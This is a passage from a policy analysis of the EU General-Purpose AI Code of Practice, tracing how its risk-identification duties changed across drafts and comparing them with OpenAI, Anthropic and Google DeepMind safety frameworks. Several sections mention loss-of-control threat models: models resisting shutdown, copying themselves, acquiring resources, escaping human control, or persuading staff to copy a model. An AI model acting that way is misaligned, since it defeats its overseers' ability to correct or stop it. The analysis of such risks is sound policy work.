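| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 16 on autonomy or self-reasoning |

No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research, and none tested collusion or conflict between AI systems. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 concerned misalignment, and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories, which a model could have and still resist being shut down.

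The high figure for harmful manipulation is misleading. It comes almost entirely from questions on hallucination and bias, and factual questions count as tests of hallucination. Answers to such questions are weak evidence of whether a model could change how someone votes. The totals may also count a question more than once, because a question can test several things.

*Bench-2-CoP* shows that the six benchmarks it examined offer a risk model little to work with, but this may not be true of other benchmarks. Five of the six are tests that developers report using, including two specialised tests of bias and truthfulness, and the sixth is a newer set of questions. The paper left out tests of technical performance, such as coding accuracy. Its survey listed a biosecurity test from SecureBio that OpenAI and Anthropic had used, but the six include neither that test nor Cybench.

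The dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues covers all four specified risks, though they describe their matching of benchmarks to risks as open to dispute. Its scores mostly reflect how safely a model responds to harmful requests. They help a signatory estimate how often safeguards would deny an attacker the model's help, as in the calculation that reduced €54 million to €32 million. They do not measure how much that help would benefit an attacker who got it.

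Murray and colleagues accept that benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for trials that compare attackers with and without AI. Such trials would give better evidence, but they are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one with a state intelligence service. Trials also cover only existing models, whereas a scale based on benchmark tasks can extend to future ones. The researchers suggest recording predictions before a trial and comparing them with the results. Until someone has done this for several steps, the mapping from benchmark to parameter remains the least tested part of the method.

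### Whether a signatory needs numbers

The Code lets a signatory describe every risk in words. Its qualitative examples would make little sense if the state of the art always included numbers. The AI Office could also hardly insist on exact figures, since the researchers who produced the most detailed ones advise against relying on them.

The best format probably depends on the risk. For cyber offence, there are historical data on attacks and damage, benchmarks that test at least some relevant skills, and a published method. A signatory that reported the risk only as "moderate" would struggle to explain why it ignored them, and could easily give a range in euros with the main assumptions.

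Loss of control has no baseline without AI and almost no history, so a written description supported by a few calculations, like the one on hidden behaviour, may reflect the evidence better than a single probability. Harmful manipulation is easier to quantify, but only in part. A signatory can measure how often a model changes people's minds in an experiment, but it would struggle to estimate in euros the harm from a referendum that voters don't trust.

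## How four versions of the Code changed the duties

Independent experts wrote the Code in four versions between November 2024 and July 2025. The European Commission published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 14 November 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 19 December 2024 and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 11 March 2025. The chairs were meant to finish by 2 May 2025 but took almost ten weeks longer.

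The text became shorter towards the end. The second draft had 19 Commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, the third had 16, and the final version has ten. A shorter text can still be more demanding, so the duties have to be compared one at a time:

| Duty | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risks | Six, including automated AI research and large-scale discrimination | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Four | The same four |
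| Other risks | Signatories "may identify" them | Signatories are "encouraged" to consider them | Signatories "shall" select those they can reasonably foresee | Signatories list those that "could" stem from the model, then decide |
| Scenarios and pathways | Pathways to each risk, with their probability | Pathways to each risk and its sources | At least one scenario per risk, containing pathways and sources | "Appropriate" scenarios, plus separate modelling of pathways |
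| Evidence not tied to one model | "Model-agnostic evidence", where applicable | "Model-independent evidence", where applicable | "Model-independent information" for every risk | The same name, with breadth and depth to suit the risk |
| Standard for modelling | "Robust" methods | "Rigorous" and "state-of-the-art" methods | "Appropriate" methods | "At least state-of-the-art" methods |

Organisations and individuals sent 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the third draft's opening statement. The form for the first survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gave participants two weeks to reply. It allowed 2,000 characters for each comment on the copyright rules but only 500, roughly 80 words, for each comment on the list of systemic risks. Responses were to be kept confidential, so the public record of who wanted what consists mainly of the chairs' summaries,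 which rarely name anyone, and statements that participants published themselves.

### From six mandatory risks to four

The first draft's "taxonomy" classified systemic risks by type, nature and source. Signatories had to treat six types as systemic: cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control, automated AI research and development, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

The taxonomy had eight headings under "nature", such as who drives the risk, whether they intend harm, and whether the harm is visible while it happens. These headings described a risk but did not explain why it was systemic. In the second draft, the chairs published the considerations they had used to choose the mandatory risks, including speed, irreversibility and the ability of a few people to do great damage. The final text keeps these among its six contributing characteristics. It drops the headings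 on actors and intent, which would have helped signatories write scenarios.

**Automated AI research** was on the list for only five weeks. The first draft included it because it could greatly speed up AI development, with unpredictable results. The second draft moved almost the same words into its description of "loss of human oversight", a risk that the third draft went back to calling "loss of control". In explaining the second draft, the chairs wrote that model capabilities "are not risks in themselves". They did not apply this remark to automated research in particular, but it fits, because automating research is a capability that leads to harm only if something else goes wrong.

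The move still narrowed the duty. Suppose a company uses its models to do research five times faster and releases new versions before outside experts have finished testing the old ones. Its managers can correct or shut down every model, so nobody has lost control. Under the first draft, the company would have had to analyse this danger as a separate risk. Under the final text, it must do so only if it identifies the danger on the open track.

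The description of **manipulation** also became narrower. The first draft included large-scale misinformation and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". It would have covered a chatbot that mistakenly gave millions of people the wrong voting date. The second draft required a link to high-impact capabilities, and the final text requires strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which excludes the chatbot's mistake.

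**CBRN risks** went the other way. The first two drafts described them as enabling weapons attacks, whereas the final text includes accidents.

### Why discrimination left the mandatory list

The first draft included "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies" as a mandatory risk. The second draft kept it but tied it to "model propensities" and excluded both intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. The third draft no longer made it mandatory and put risks to fundamental rights on a separate list for "potential consideration".

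The second draft's wording shows why discrimination was hard to defend as a systemic risk. The AI Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, but the draft based discrimination entirely on propensities. No other entry did this. The entries for cyber offence, manipulation and loss of oversight all mentioned advanced capabilities, and the entry for CBRN risks referred to lower barriers for attackers. Whether discrimination can meet the Act's condition is still disputed.

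The second draft also used three practical considerations to choose risks: major international frameworks should recognise the risk, providers should be able to assess it at the level of the model, and existing work should show that assessment is possible. Discrimination fits the third consideration well, since researchers have tested models for bias for years. It fits the second less well, because a developer can measure whether its model scores some names lower than others, but the harm also depends on how an employer uses the scores. The final text lists none of these considerations. This helps anyone arguing for a less familiar risk, because a signatory can no longer cite a lack of established practice as a listed reason to leave it out.

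Critics such as Hacker and colleagues argued for a longer list because they thought the drafters gave too little weight to fundamental rights. Carey made a similar criticism of the third draft.

Others objected to what remained on the list. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face criticised the decision to "enshrine two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk". It argued that this, together with weaker transparency rules, was worrying for smaller organisations and conflicted with the aim of a future-proof Code. This argument concerns which risks belong on a mandatory list and does not by itself support adding others. Hugging Face welcomed other parts of the draft, including the criteria for evidence and the attention to past incidents.

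In a box in the second draft, the AI Office noted that the definition of systemic risk must apply uniformly to all providers, including those that do not sign the Code, and suggested that the lists of risks might belong in its own guidelines. That would have made the lists relevant to companies such as Meta that declined to sign, and would have taken the decision about which risks to list away from the independent experts. The lists stayed in the Code, as Appendix 1.

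The chairs described their approach in the third draft as a cautious balance between guidance for signatories and a process that "remains practical and feasible". The final text requires less on discrimination than the first two drafts did. A signatory that would have had to analyse discrimination for every model may now conclude that the risk isn't systemic and analyse it no further.

### The search for further risks

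The duty to look beyond the mandatory list grew with each version. The first draft made this optional, as signatories "may consider additional risks". It also weakened the mandatory list through another provision, which required signatories to determine which risks were "particularly relevant" to their model. A company could have argued that discrimination was not particularly relevant to a coding model. The second draft removed that argument by requiring signatories to include all the selected risks.

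The second draft was inconsistent about whether signatories had to consider further risks. In its taxonomy, signatories "commit to considering" harms such as privacy infringements and interference with critical infrastructure, but its Commitment on identification only "invited" them to draw on the same list.

The third draft made the duty binding. Signatories had to select any other systemic risks that they could reasonably foresee their model posing and that were specific to its high-impact capabilities. Its weakness was that the duty applied only after a signatory had foreseen a risk, and the draft did not require signatories to record the candidates they had considered and rejected.

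The final text fixes this by separating the list of possible harms from the decision about which to include. Under the third draft, a company that suspected, without much evidence, that its chatbot worsens depression could have said that it did not foresee a systemic risk and moved on. Under the final text, the company has to list the harm and examine it, even if it then decides not to include it. The final text therefore requires more than any of the drafts for everything except discrimination and the other harms that were once mandatory.

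The final text asks for less exploratory work and research than the earlier drafts did. The first draft required "significant amounts" of exploratory work, in which signatories would "strive to identify new risks" beyond those they already knew. The second draft proposed that larger companies spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research. The final text ties open-ended testing to risks that the signatory has already identified.

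The other area is outside participation. The second draft invited signatories to bring civil society, academics and governments into the identification process, and the third listed the views of groups likely to be affected as a relevant consideration. The final procedure includes outside views only if the signatory chooses to gather model-independent information through interviews or consultations.

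Another change between the first and second drafts may have made companies more willing to look for risks. The first draft required a company to give the AI Office the same safety report it used for its own decisions. Some respondents warned that this could lead legal departments to require strict approval before staff could research systemic risks at all. The chairs dropped the rule and instead asked signatories to give their reasons for releasing a model. The objection is plausible, since a company that must hand over every internal doubt has an incentive to record fewer. But the rule would also have made it harder for a company to show officials a more reassuring analysis than its managers saw.

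### Scenarios and pathways to harm

The first draft required signatories to identify the pathways by which their model could produce each risk and the probability of the risk materialising through those pathways, but it did not require scenarios. The second draft defined a pathway as a series of interconnected events, conditions or factors that leads to the risk. It used scenarios only in supporting roles, for example as one possible way to define a level of unacceptable risk.

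In the third draft, a new Measure required at least one scenario for each selected risk, setting out the "pathways to harm" and the sources of the risk. Signatories also had to take into account reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses, "whether negligent, reckless, or wilful". The chairs said they wanted a better link between identifying a risk and analysing it.

The final text still requires scenarios but no longer specifies what they must contain. They need only be "appropriate", including in number and level of detail. The AI Office would now have to argue that a vague one-sentence scenario is not appropriate, whereas under the third draft it could have rejected one simply because it contained no pathway and no source of risk.

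On the other hand, signatories might have come to treat "at least one" as the normal number. A company that wrote one scenario for biological weapons, about an amateur, would have met the third draft's minimum without considering a trained scientist. Under the final text, it must justify why one is enough. The change therefore favours careful signatories but leaves officials with less certainty when they deal with careless ones.

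The final Code loosened a condition for reusing earlier analysis. Under the third draft, a company could rely on its analysis of a "safe originator model" for a model derived from it only if the company foresaw no "new or different" scenarios. The chairs admitted that too broad a rule could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for criticism. The final text changed the condition to no "materially different" scenario. This sensibly excludes trivial variations, but the company makes the first judgement about what is material.

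### The standard for modelling

Demands on signatories grew most in risk modelling, and most of that increase came in the final text. In the second draft, modelling was an example of a "rigorous" method for finding pathways, and the techniques had to be state of the art. In the third, it was an example of an "appropriate" method for writing scenarios, and the chairs stressed that such methods "can be useful but are not mandatory". Only the estimate of risk still needed rigorous, state-of-the-art techniques. Under that draft, a signatory could have met the duty on pathways by asking a few experts to sketch a pathway in a meeting.

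Four months later, the final Code made modelling a separate duty for every identified risk and required methods that were at least state of the art. The pathways that the third draft had placed inside each scenario moved into this step, which explains why the Code has two duties that seem to overlap. The rule on scenarios became shorter, but companies must still describe pathways. Together, the two Measures require more work than the March 2025 draft did.

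The definition of "state of the art" also became stricter. The second draft applied the term to model-testing methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best. According to the chairs, the third draft's definition took into account industry consensus and guidance from the AI Office. The final glossary defines the term as going beyond best practice, so a company can no longer rely on what its competitors do, as it could have in March 2025.

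The third draft reduced the work of meeting high standards by letting a signatory skip a more sophisticated test if a simple but rigorous one conclusively ruled out some level of risk. A recital in the final text, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) reproduces, extends this from tests to any "process, measure, methodology, method, or technique", though it is unclear whether that includes the duty on modelling. A small company with a modest model might still rely on the recital when deciding how many scenarios to write.

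### Evidence not tied to one model

The name of this duty changed twice. The first draft called for "model-agnostic evidence" and the second for "model-independent evidence", which it defined as evidence a company can collect "without having access to a specific model". The third draft changed the name to "model-independent information", and the final text kept it.

The second draft's definition was clearer than the final one. It would plainly have covered a competitor's published trial, which anyone can read without access to the model, and a review of training data, which a company can do before it has trained anything. Both are hard to classify under the final wording. One advantage of the final definition is that it refers to usefulness across several models, which gives signatories a reason to ask whether a finding applies to their own.

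The first draft listed four methods. The second added records of past incidents, and the third added web searches, reviews of training data, and interviews or panels with experts, for a total of eight. The third draft also removed a qualifier that had limited the duty to cases where such evidence was "applicable" to the signatory's models. The final text keeps the eight methods and strengthens the duty slightly by making this information part of the list of candidate risks as well as the later analysis.

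### The performance indicators that disappeared

The first two drafts were supposed to have three layers: commitments, measures that spelled them out, and key performance indicators (KPIs) that showed whether a company had met them. The first draft had almost no KPIs, and the survey asked participants to propose one for every measure. The second draft listed dozens of "potential" KPIs. Under these, for its highest-risk models, a company would use an average of two forms of model-independent evidence in its report. At least 80% of its tests for the highest level of risk would be state of the art. It would also spend 75% as many engineering hours on bringing out a model's abilities in those tests as it spent on its largest project unrelated to safety.

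The third draft removed all the indicators, and according to its opening statement, readers should not expect any in the final Code. The chairs explained several times in their notes that the indicators were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the number without achieving its purpose. They added that the target for engineering hours did not suit the size and structure of many providers and would not have been sufficient anyway. techUK (2025), a British technology industry body, called the removal a major change and linked the wider reorganisation to efforts to cut redundancy and make the text clearer.

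The chairs' objection holds for the indicators related to the duties on risk identification and evidence. A report with three forms of evidence on cyber-attacks and one on biological weapons would reach the average of two, and so would a report with two quick web searches on each. A laboratory trial with 153 participants would count for no more than one quick web search.

Another indicator measured the share of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. Suppose a company identified the five mandatory risks and two others, such as harm to mental health, but could define a level only for the first five. It would score 5 ÷ 7, or 71%. Dropping the two extra risks would raise its score to 100%, so the indicator would have rewarded the company for identifying fewer risks.

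Respondents also told the chairs that fixed levels might not be appropriate for every kind of risk. The third draft therefore made the levels mandatory only for the selected risks, which made it less burdensome to add others to the list. The final text keeps that flexibility.

The argument for indicators was that they would give providers certainty about how to comply. The first draft stated that providers should understand as clearly as possible how to satisfy each rule. A small company without a large legal team could check a percentage more easily than it could judge whether its evidence was "appropriate". Numerical targets would also have let officials compare companies. The third draft replaced the indicators with what it called "sharpened" reporting commitments, so the AI Office now has to read a company's explanation and decide whether it is good enough.

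Losing the indicators changed little for risk identification and modelling. The second draft had attached none to its Commitments on identifying risks, analysing them or comparing them with acceptable levels, and the chairs had labelled its other indicators preliminary.

The Code moved further away from numbers in the duty to estimate risk, where the final text requires less than the third draft did. The third draft dropped indicators of company performance but brought back "systemic risk indicators", measurements of how close a model is to a dangerous level. It required signatories to state their estimates quantitatively where possible and appropriate, and to use best efforts to express the selected risks through such indicators. Words could supplement the figures, or replace them where numbers were inadequate. The final text lets signatories choose words, scores or figures from the start.

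## Developers' threat modelling before 2025 compared with the Code

Developers studied the dangers of their models before the EU required it. From 2023, a few published their methods, first in reports on single models and later in company-wide policies, often called frontier safety frameworks. These policies were voluntary, and each company decided which risks to cover and how to study them.

### Who published what

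OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, is the earliest of the major documents and reports on one model's risks and safeguards. In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024.

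Also in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to evaluate their models for severe risks, put safeguards in place and publish a framework. The commitments did not prescribe a list of risks or a way of modelling them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies.

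Four more companies joined later, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some of these frameworks, such as Cohere's and xAI's, date from February 2025, when two drafts of the Code were already public. IBM and Samsung published narrower documents. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral AI had signed the Code by then.

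A company that published nothing may still have studied its risks. In what follows, a gap means that the company did not publish the work, unless it stated that it had left something out. At the end of 2024, the three companies with the longest record compared with the Code's duties as follows:

| Duty in the Code | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open search for risks | Outside experts, plus a standing search for "unknown unknowns" | A search for missed threats, limited to catastrophes | A few high-risk domains |
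| Four specified risks | All four, with loss of control treated as "model autonomy" | CBRN and part of loss of control; cyber offence under study; manipulation left out | Biological weapons, cyber offence and autonomy; manipulation left out |
| Model-independent evidence | Some research cited, but no record for each risk | Kinds of sources named, but not their content | Initial research mentioned |
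| Written scenarios | None of the path to harm | An outline for autonomous models | Short reasons for each capability level |
| Pathway modelling | Fragments, as reasons for thresholds | A duty to map threats since October 2024 | Paths to harm studied in order to set capability levels |

### The search for risks

For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, law, healthcare and nuclear risk. It guessed which areas were most dangerous, tested them and adjusted the guess. It chose the areas based on problems with earlier models and on what users wanted to do with the technology. Besides weapons and cybersecurity, the resulting 12-item list included privacy, economic impacts, biased treatment of different groups, and overreliance on the model. Most of these also appear among the Code's examples of candidate risks.

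The broad search led OpenAI to argue in 2023 that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models improve, even though they tend to become rarer. Users who find a model reliable on familiar subjects stop checking it on unfamiliar ones. A signatory assessing whether hallucinations can be a systemic risk could use this reasoning to connect the propensity to hallucinate to an advanced capability.

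OpenAI also admitted that its choice of experts had probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms. Most of the experts had studied or worked at a high level, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI used a broader group for a later model. The *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them and whose work included "exploratory discovery of additional novel risks". The final Code requires less exploratory testing than this.

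The company-wide policies were much narrower than the GPT-4 list. OpenAI limited its framework to catastrophes, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people, and tracked four categories of risk. It treated bias and hallucination as separate work. Anthropic set a similar threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and counted only harm that a model causes directly. The Code's open track requires developers to ask whether their model might, for example, worsen depression among its users. Neither policy required this, though both companies did other research on lesser harms.

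OpenAI's framework required its Preparedness team to look continually for "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers outside the four categories, and to make the case for any new category it found. The Code's open track likewise requires signatories to look beyond the four specified risks. However, OpenAI's method was less developed than its goal. In an illustrative scorecard, OpenAI rated unknown unknowns as "low" risk both before and after safeguards. That rating could only mean that nobody had found a new danger yet, which is weak evidence that a new technology is safe.

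Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was stricter on paper than the Code. For each dangerous capability level, the company had to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat that posed substantial risk. The Code requires signatories to follow a procedure, but not to prove that they have missed nothing.

But Anthropic's duty applied only to models that were "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met this test if its effective computing power, a measure that also counts better algorithms, had increased fourfold, or if there had been six months of improvements in getting more out of a model. If Anthropic had trained a model with three times the effective computing power two months after its last full assessment, the policy would not have required further testing unless the officer in charge decided otherwise. Under the Code, a signatory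 must identify the risks of every new model with systemic risk.

### Coverage of the four specified risks

METR's 2025 review lists the dangers that each of the 12 published policies covers. Matching its entries to the Code's four specified risks gives this count:

| Specified risk | Policies that cover at least part of it | Policies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 11 | Cohere |
| Cyber offence | 10 | Anthropic, Naver |
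| Loss of control | 8 | Cohere, G42, Meta, Nvidia |
| Harmful manipulation | 2 (OpenAI, Nvidia) | The other ten |

The CBRN count includes companies that considered only biological or chemical weapons, and the cyber offence count includes Cohere, whose entry mentions only malware. Anthropic's absence from the cyber row can mislead. The company had set no cyber threshold, but it named sophisticated cyber-attacks as a capability that needed "significant investigation" and promised to test for it and consult experts.

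The figure for loss of control is the least certain. Only Naver and xAI use that term. The other six list related capabilities, such as a model copying itself to new servers or automating AI research. Anthropic's and Amazon's entries include only automated research, which can speed up development without anyone losing control, so a strict count would give six. Anthropic expected to require a strong case about the risk of models "pursuing misaligned goals" once they could automate its research, which is closer to what the Code means by loss of control.

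Two companies included discrimination, which is not one of the four risks. Nvidia listed unlawful discrimination at scale, a mandatory risk in the Code's first two drafts. Cohere, whose policy focuses on its business customers, included outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. In METR's summary, neither company explains how the harm depends on advanced capabilities.

### Evidence behind the choices

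The Code's duty to gather evidence that is not tied to one model had precedents. To judge whether GPT-4 could help propagandists, OpenAI drew on other researchers' studies of its predecessor, GPT-3, which had found that the older model's political appeals were nearly as persuasive as those written by people. OpenAI inferred that GPT-4 would do better, and then had experts test it. Signatories are meant to use such findings in the same way under Measure 3.1, treating evidence about one model as a reason to suspect a risk in another and then testing for it.

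For weapons, the experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. The time saved applies only to GPT-4, but any developer could have used the search engine times as a baseline.

Anthropic relied on a wider range of evidence in 2024. It chose risks by drawing on commissioned research reports, experts, forecasters, public research and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. These sources correspond to at least three of the eight methods in Measure 3.1 (literature reviews, forecasts and expert interviews). Anthropic evidently did this work but left most of it unpublished. The policy names the kinds of sources but not the reports or their conclusions, so an outsider cannot check why biological weapons received a threshold and cyber-attacks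 did not.

The first version of Anthropic's policy also specified what to compare a model with, which the Code leaves open. Anthropic measured the added risk against search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each developer excuses its own model because competitors sell something just as dangerous.

### Scenarios and pathways to harm

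None of the three companies' policies contains a full scenario in the Code's sense. OpenAI's framework ends with two "example scenarios", but they describe decisions inside the company. In one, a new model reaches the "high" level for persuasion. An advisory group accepts the evidence, deployment stops until safeguards bring the risk down to "medium", and security staff prepare for attempts by foreign disinformation groups to steal the model. These groups are the only outsiders in the example, which does not describe what they would do with the model.

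OpenAI had probably thought about harmful events in more detail than its four categories suggest. It said it chose them by looking for the warning signs of "any catastrophic risk scenario we could reasonably envision", so it must have envisaged some scenarios, but it published only the categories. Under the Code, it would have to be able to show the AI Office the scenarios too.

OpenAI's reasons for its thresholds include fragments of pathway modelling. For cyber-attacks, it excluded the discovery of software flaws from its lowest level because the harm comes from building and using an attack. For weapons, it treated chemical and biological threats as more urgent than others because the materials are easier to obtain. Each reason involves a step that makes an attack easy or hard, but OpenAI did not connect the steps, so a reader cannot tell whether a safeguard at one step would block an attack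 or divert it.

Google DeepMind studied the paths by which a model could cause severe harm in each high-risk domain, then identified the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in that harm. It called these minimums Critical Capability Levels and tested its models against them. This is efficient because one round of modelling serves many models, but a level can become outdated without anyone noticing. If attackers found an easier route that required less help from AI, the old level would be too high, and tests against it would still look reassuring.

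Anthropic's policy of October 2024 came closest to the Code's duty. It required the company to map "the most likely and consequential threat models" before concluding that a model fell short of a dangerous capability. The policy defined these threat models as combinations of actors, attack pathways, capability bottlenecks for attackers, and types of harm. This definition covers most of what a useful scenario needs but omits the starting conditions and existing defences, although a separate assessment of Anthropic's own safeguards covered some of those defences.

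Anthropic's map had to satisfy its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, whereas a signatory's risk modelling must meet a standard that the AI Office can enforce. The policy did not require Anthropic to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, only to forecast informally how much a model's test results might improve before the next full assessment. OpenAI's weapons experts likewise did not try to judge how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 for weapons development.

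All three companies modelled misuse more fully than loss of control, for which they mainly tested capabilities. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not yet do so. Anthropic's first policy outlined a threat model for autonomous systems, listed the basic skills such a system would need to survive, and set the warning level at a 50% success rate on a set of tasks. These tests measure whether a model could escape human control if it tried.

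The policies only briefly covered whether a model would attempt such tasks (its propensity). OpenAI required "dependable evidence" that a model at the "critical" level would not begin them unless someone explicitly told it to, but its framework did not describe what evidence would be enough.

### Persuasion as a test case

The effect of a mandatory list is clearest for persuasion, because the leading developers reached different conclusions about it and one changed its position.

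OpenAI's experts had concluded in 2023 that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. The company then made persuasion one of its four tracked categories and defined four levels:

| Level | What the model's content can do | OpenAI's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade as well as a low-quality article | Negligible |
| Medium | Persuade as well as typical human writing or conversation | Like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
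| High | Persuade as well as a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Control of nation states and interference with democracy |

OpenAI allowed itself to release models rated "medium" after safeguards. The referendum scenario would fit that level, because the consultancy relies on the number of conversations and the model does not have to be more persuasive than an ordinary person. OpenAI had identified the danger of cheap, large-scale persuasion and classified it as acceptable. That judgement might have been defensible in 2023, but without a scenario that included the numbers of voters and conversations, nobody could tell whether "medium" persuasion was enough to change a close result.

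The framework also proposed tests, but gave placeholder figures instead of real results. Some would measure influence on the public, such as changes in political beliefs after long conversations with a digital "friend". Others would measure whether the model could trick employees into revealing passwords or copying OpenAI's own model. Changing voters' beliefs and tricking employees involve different pathways and different defences, so a single persuasion score would hide which was dangerous.

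Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments. Its 2023 policy effectively excluded it by covering only direct damage, not "broader societal processes" in which AI plays an indirect role. A swayed referendum that caused no deaths or obvious financial loss would hardly have counted. In 2024 the company recognised the risk of highly persuasive models and was consulting experts, but believed the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. It also linked to its own research on measuring persuasiveness, so it had studied the subject and left it out deliberately.

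In April 2025, OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*. The revised version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company moved nuclear and radiological threats, and autonomous replication, to a list of areas for further research. The new framework tracks fewer of the Code's specified risks than the old one did, although the Code's third draft had settled on all four a month earlier.

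The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to count under the updated framework. Persuasion arguably meets the first three criteria, but it could fail the fourth because political propaganda is old, or the fifth because its effects usually build up slowly. Failing one is enough to exclude it. The Code's six contributing characteristics resemble these criteria, but a signatory does not have to find all six, and does not apply them at all to the four specified risks.

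Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion from the framework. It also reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular purpose). Adler was still glad that OpenAI had updated the framework, and others praised its clearer categories.

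There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision, because nobody has a good test for whether a model persuades like a country-wide change agent, and a threshold nobody can measure gives little protection. Restrictions on political use may prevent more harm than a score would. But the restrictions depend on OpenAI recognising political use, and the consultancy in the scenario describes its work as market research. A written scenario would have exposed that gap. OpenAI signed the Code within months of the change and so took on a duty to produce scenarios, modelling and estimates for harmful manipulation, the subject it had just removed from its framework.

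### What the comparisons measured

In its 2024 review, METR found nine elements that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared. In its 2025 review, it checked the nine newer policies for the same elements. All 12 described how the company would update its policy, 11 covered model security and 11 covered safeguards at release. Nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting a release, and seven gave conditions for halting development.

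This method cannot find a practice that the three original companies lacked. None of the nine elements concerns how a company searches for new risks, what outside evidence it collects, or whether it writes scenarios. METR describes threat models as the context for thresholds, and reports which dangers each policy names but not how well the company analysed them. The review is therefore good evidence that companies agreed on thresholds and safeguards, but provides little evidence of how they identified and modelled risks.

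Stelling and colleagues directly compared industry practice with the Code in *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (April 2025). They collected passages relevant to each measure for providers of models with systemic risk from more than a dozen companies' public documents, such as safety frameworks and reports on single models. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies, but they did not claim that these companies would comply with the Code.

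They used the third draft of the Code because the final text did not yet exist. The final Code requires much more risk modelling, so a passage that matched the draft might fall well short of it. The overall figure also covers 16 Commitments, including security and internal governance, for which companies had more existing practices, so a majority could have precedents even if few companies wrote scenarios.

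### Existing practice or a new burden

On one reading, the Code mostly records what careful companies already did. Nearly every published policy covers CBRN and cyber offence, and Anthropic's mapping of threats resembles the Code's scenarios and modelling. The drafters could point to real examples when a company objected that a duty was impossible. Existing practice was also partly a response to governments. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its policy in the spirit of proposals from the UK, the EU and the US. In October 2023 the British government published best practices for such policies, and *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, evaluated the first version of Anthropic's policy against them.

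Other commentators saw the Code as a much larger step. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices", and cited a report that found fewer than half of the companies reviewed had described substantial tests for dangers such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would shift developers towards safer practices. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, called the Code the first major effort to turn high-level principles into enforceable measures, and thought its success would depend on whether officials had the will and capacity to enforce it.

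How much the Code added depended on the company. Almost every duty had a precedent somewhere, but no company had combined them. OpenAI had searched broadly for risks and covered manipulation but had not published scenarios, while Anthropic required a map of pathways to harm but left manipulation out. For both companies, the Code's rules on biological weapons probably meant more documentation and closer attention to probability. Its rules on manipulation and lesser harms required analysis that their own policies did not. Nearly all of the Code may have been new to a company with no published framework, such as Mistral AI, although it may have done some similar work without publishing it.

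The Code also makes it harder for developers to drop a risk. OpenAI could remove persuasion from its framework by issuing a new version, and Anthropic has replaced its policy several times, most recently with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it now organises around risk reports. A signatory can still revise its Framework, but it must keep assessing all four specified risks while it relies on the Chapter.

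## How signatories carry out and document the duties

The Code requires a signatory to document its risk assessment, but not to publish most of it. The AI Office receives the main results of identification and modelling and can ask for the reasoning behind them. Others see only summaries and whatever else a company chooses to publish. The documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published since August 2025 are therefore better evidence of how the companies organise this work than of how well they do it.

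### What the AI Office receives

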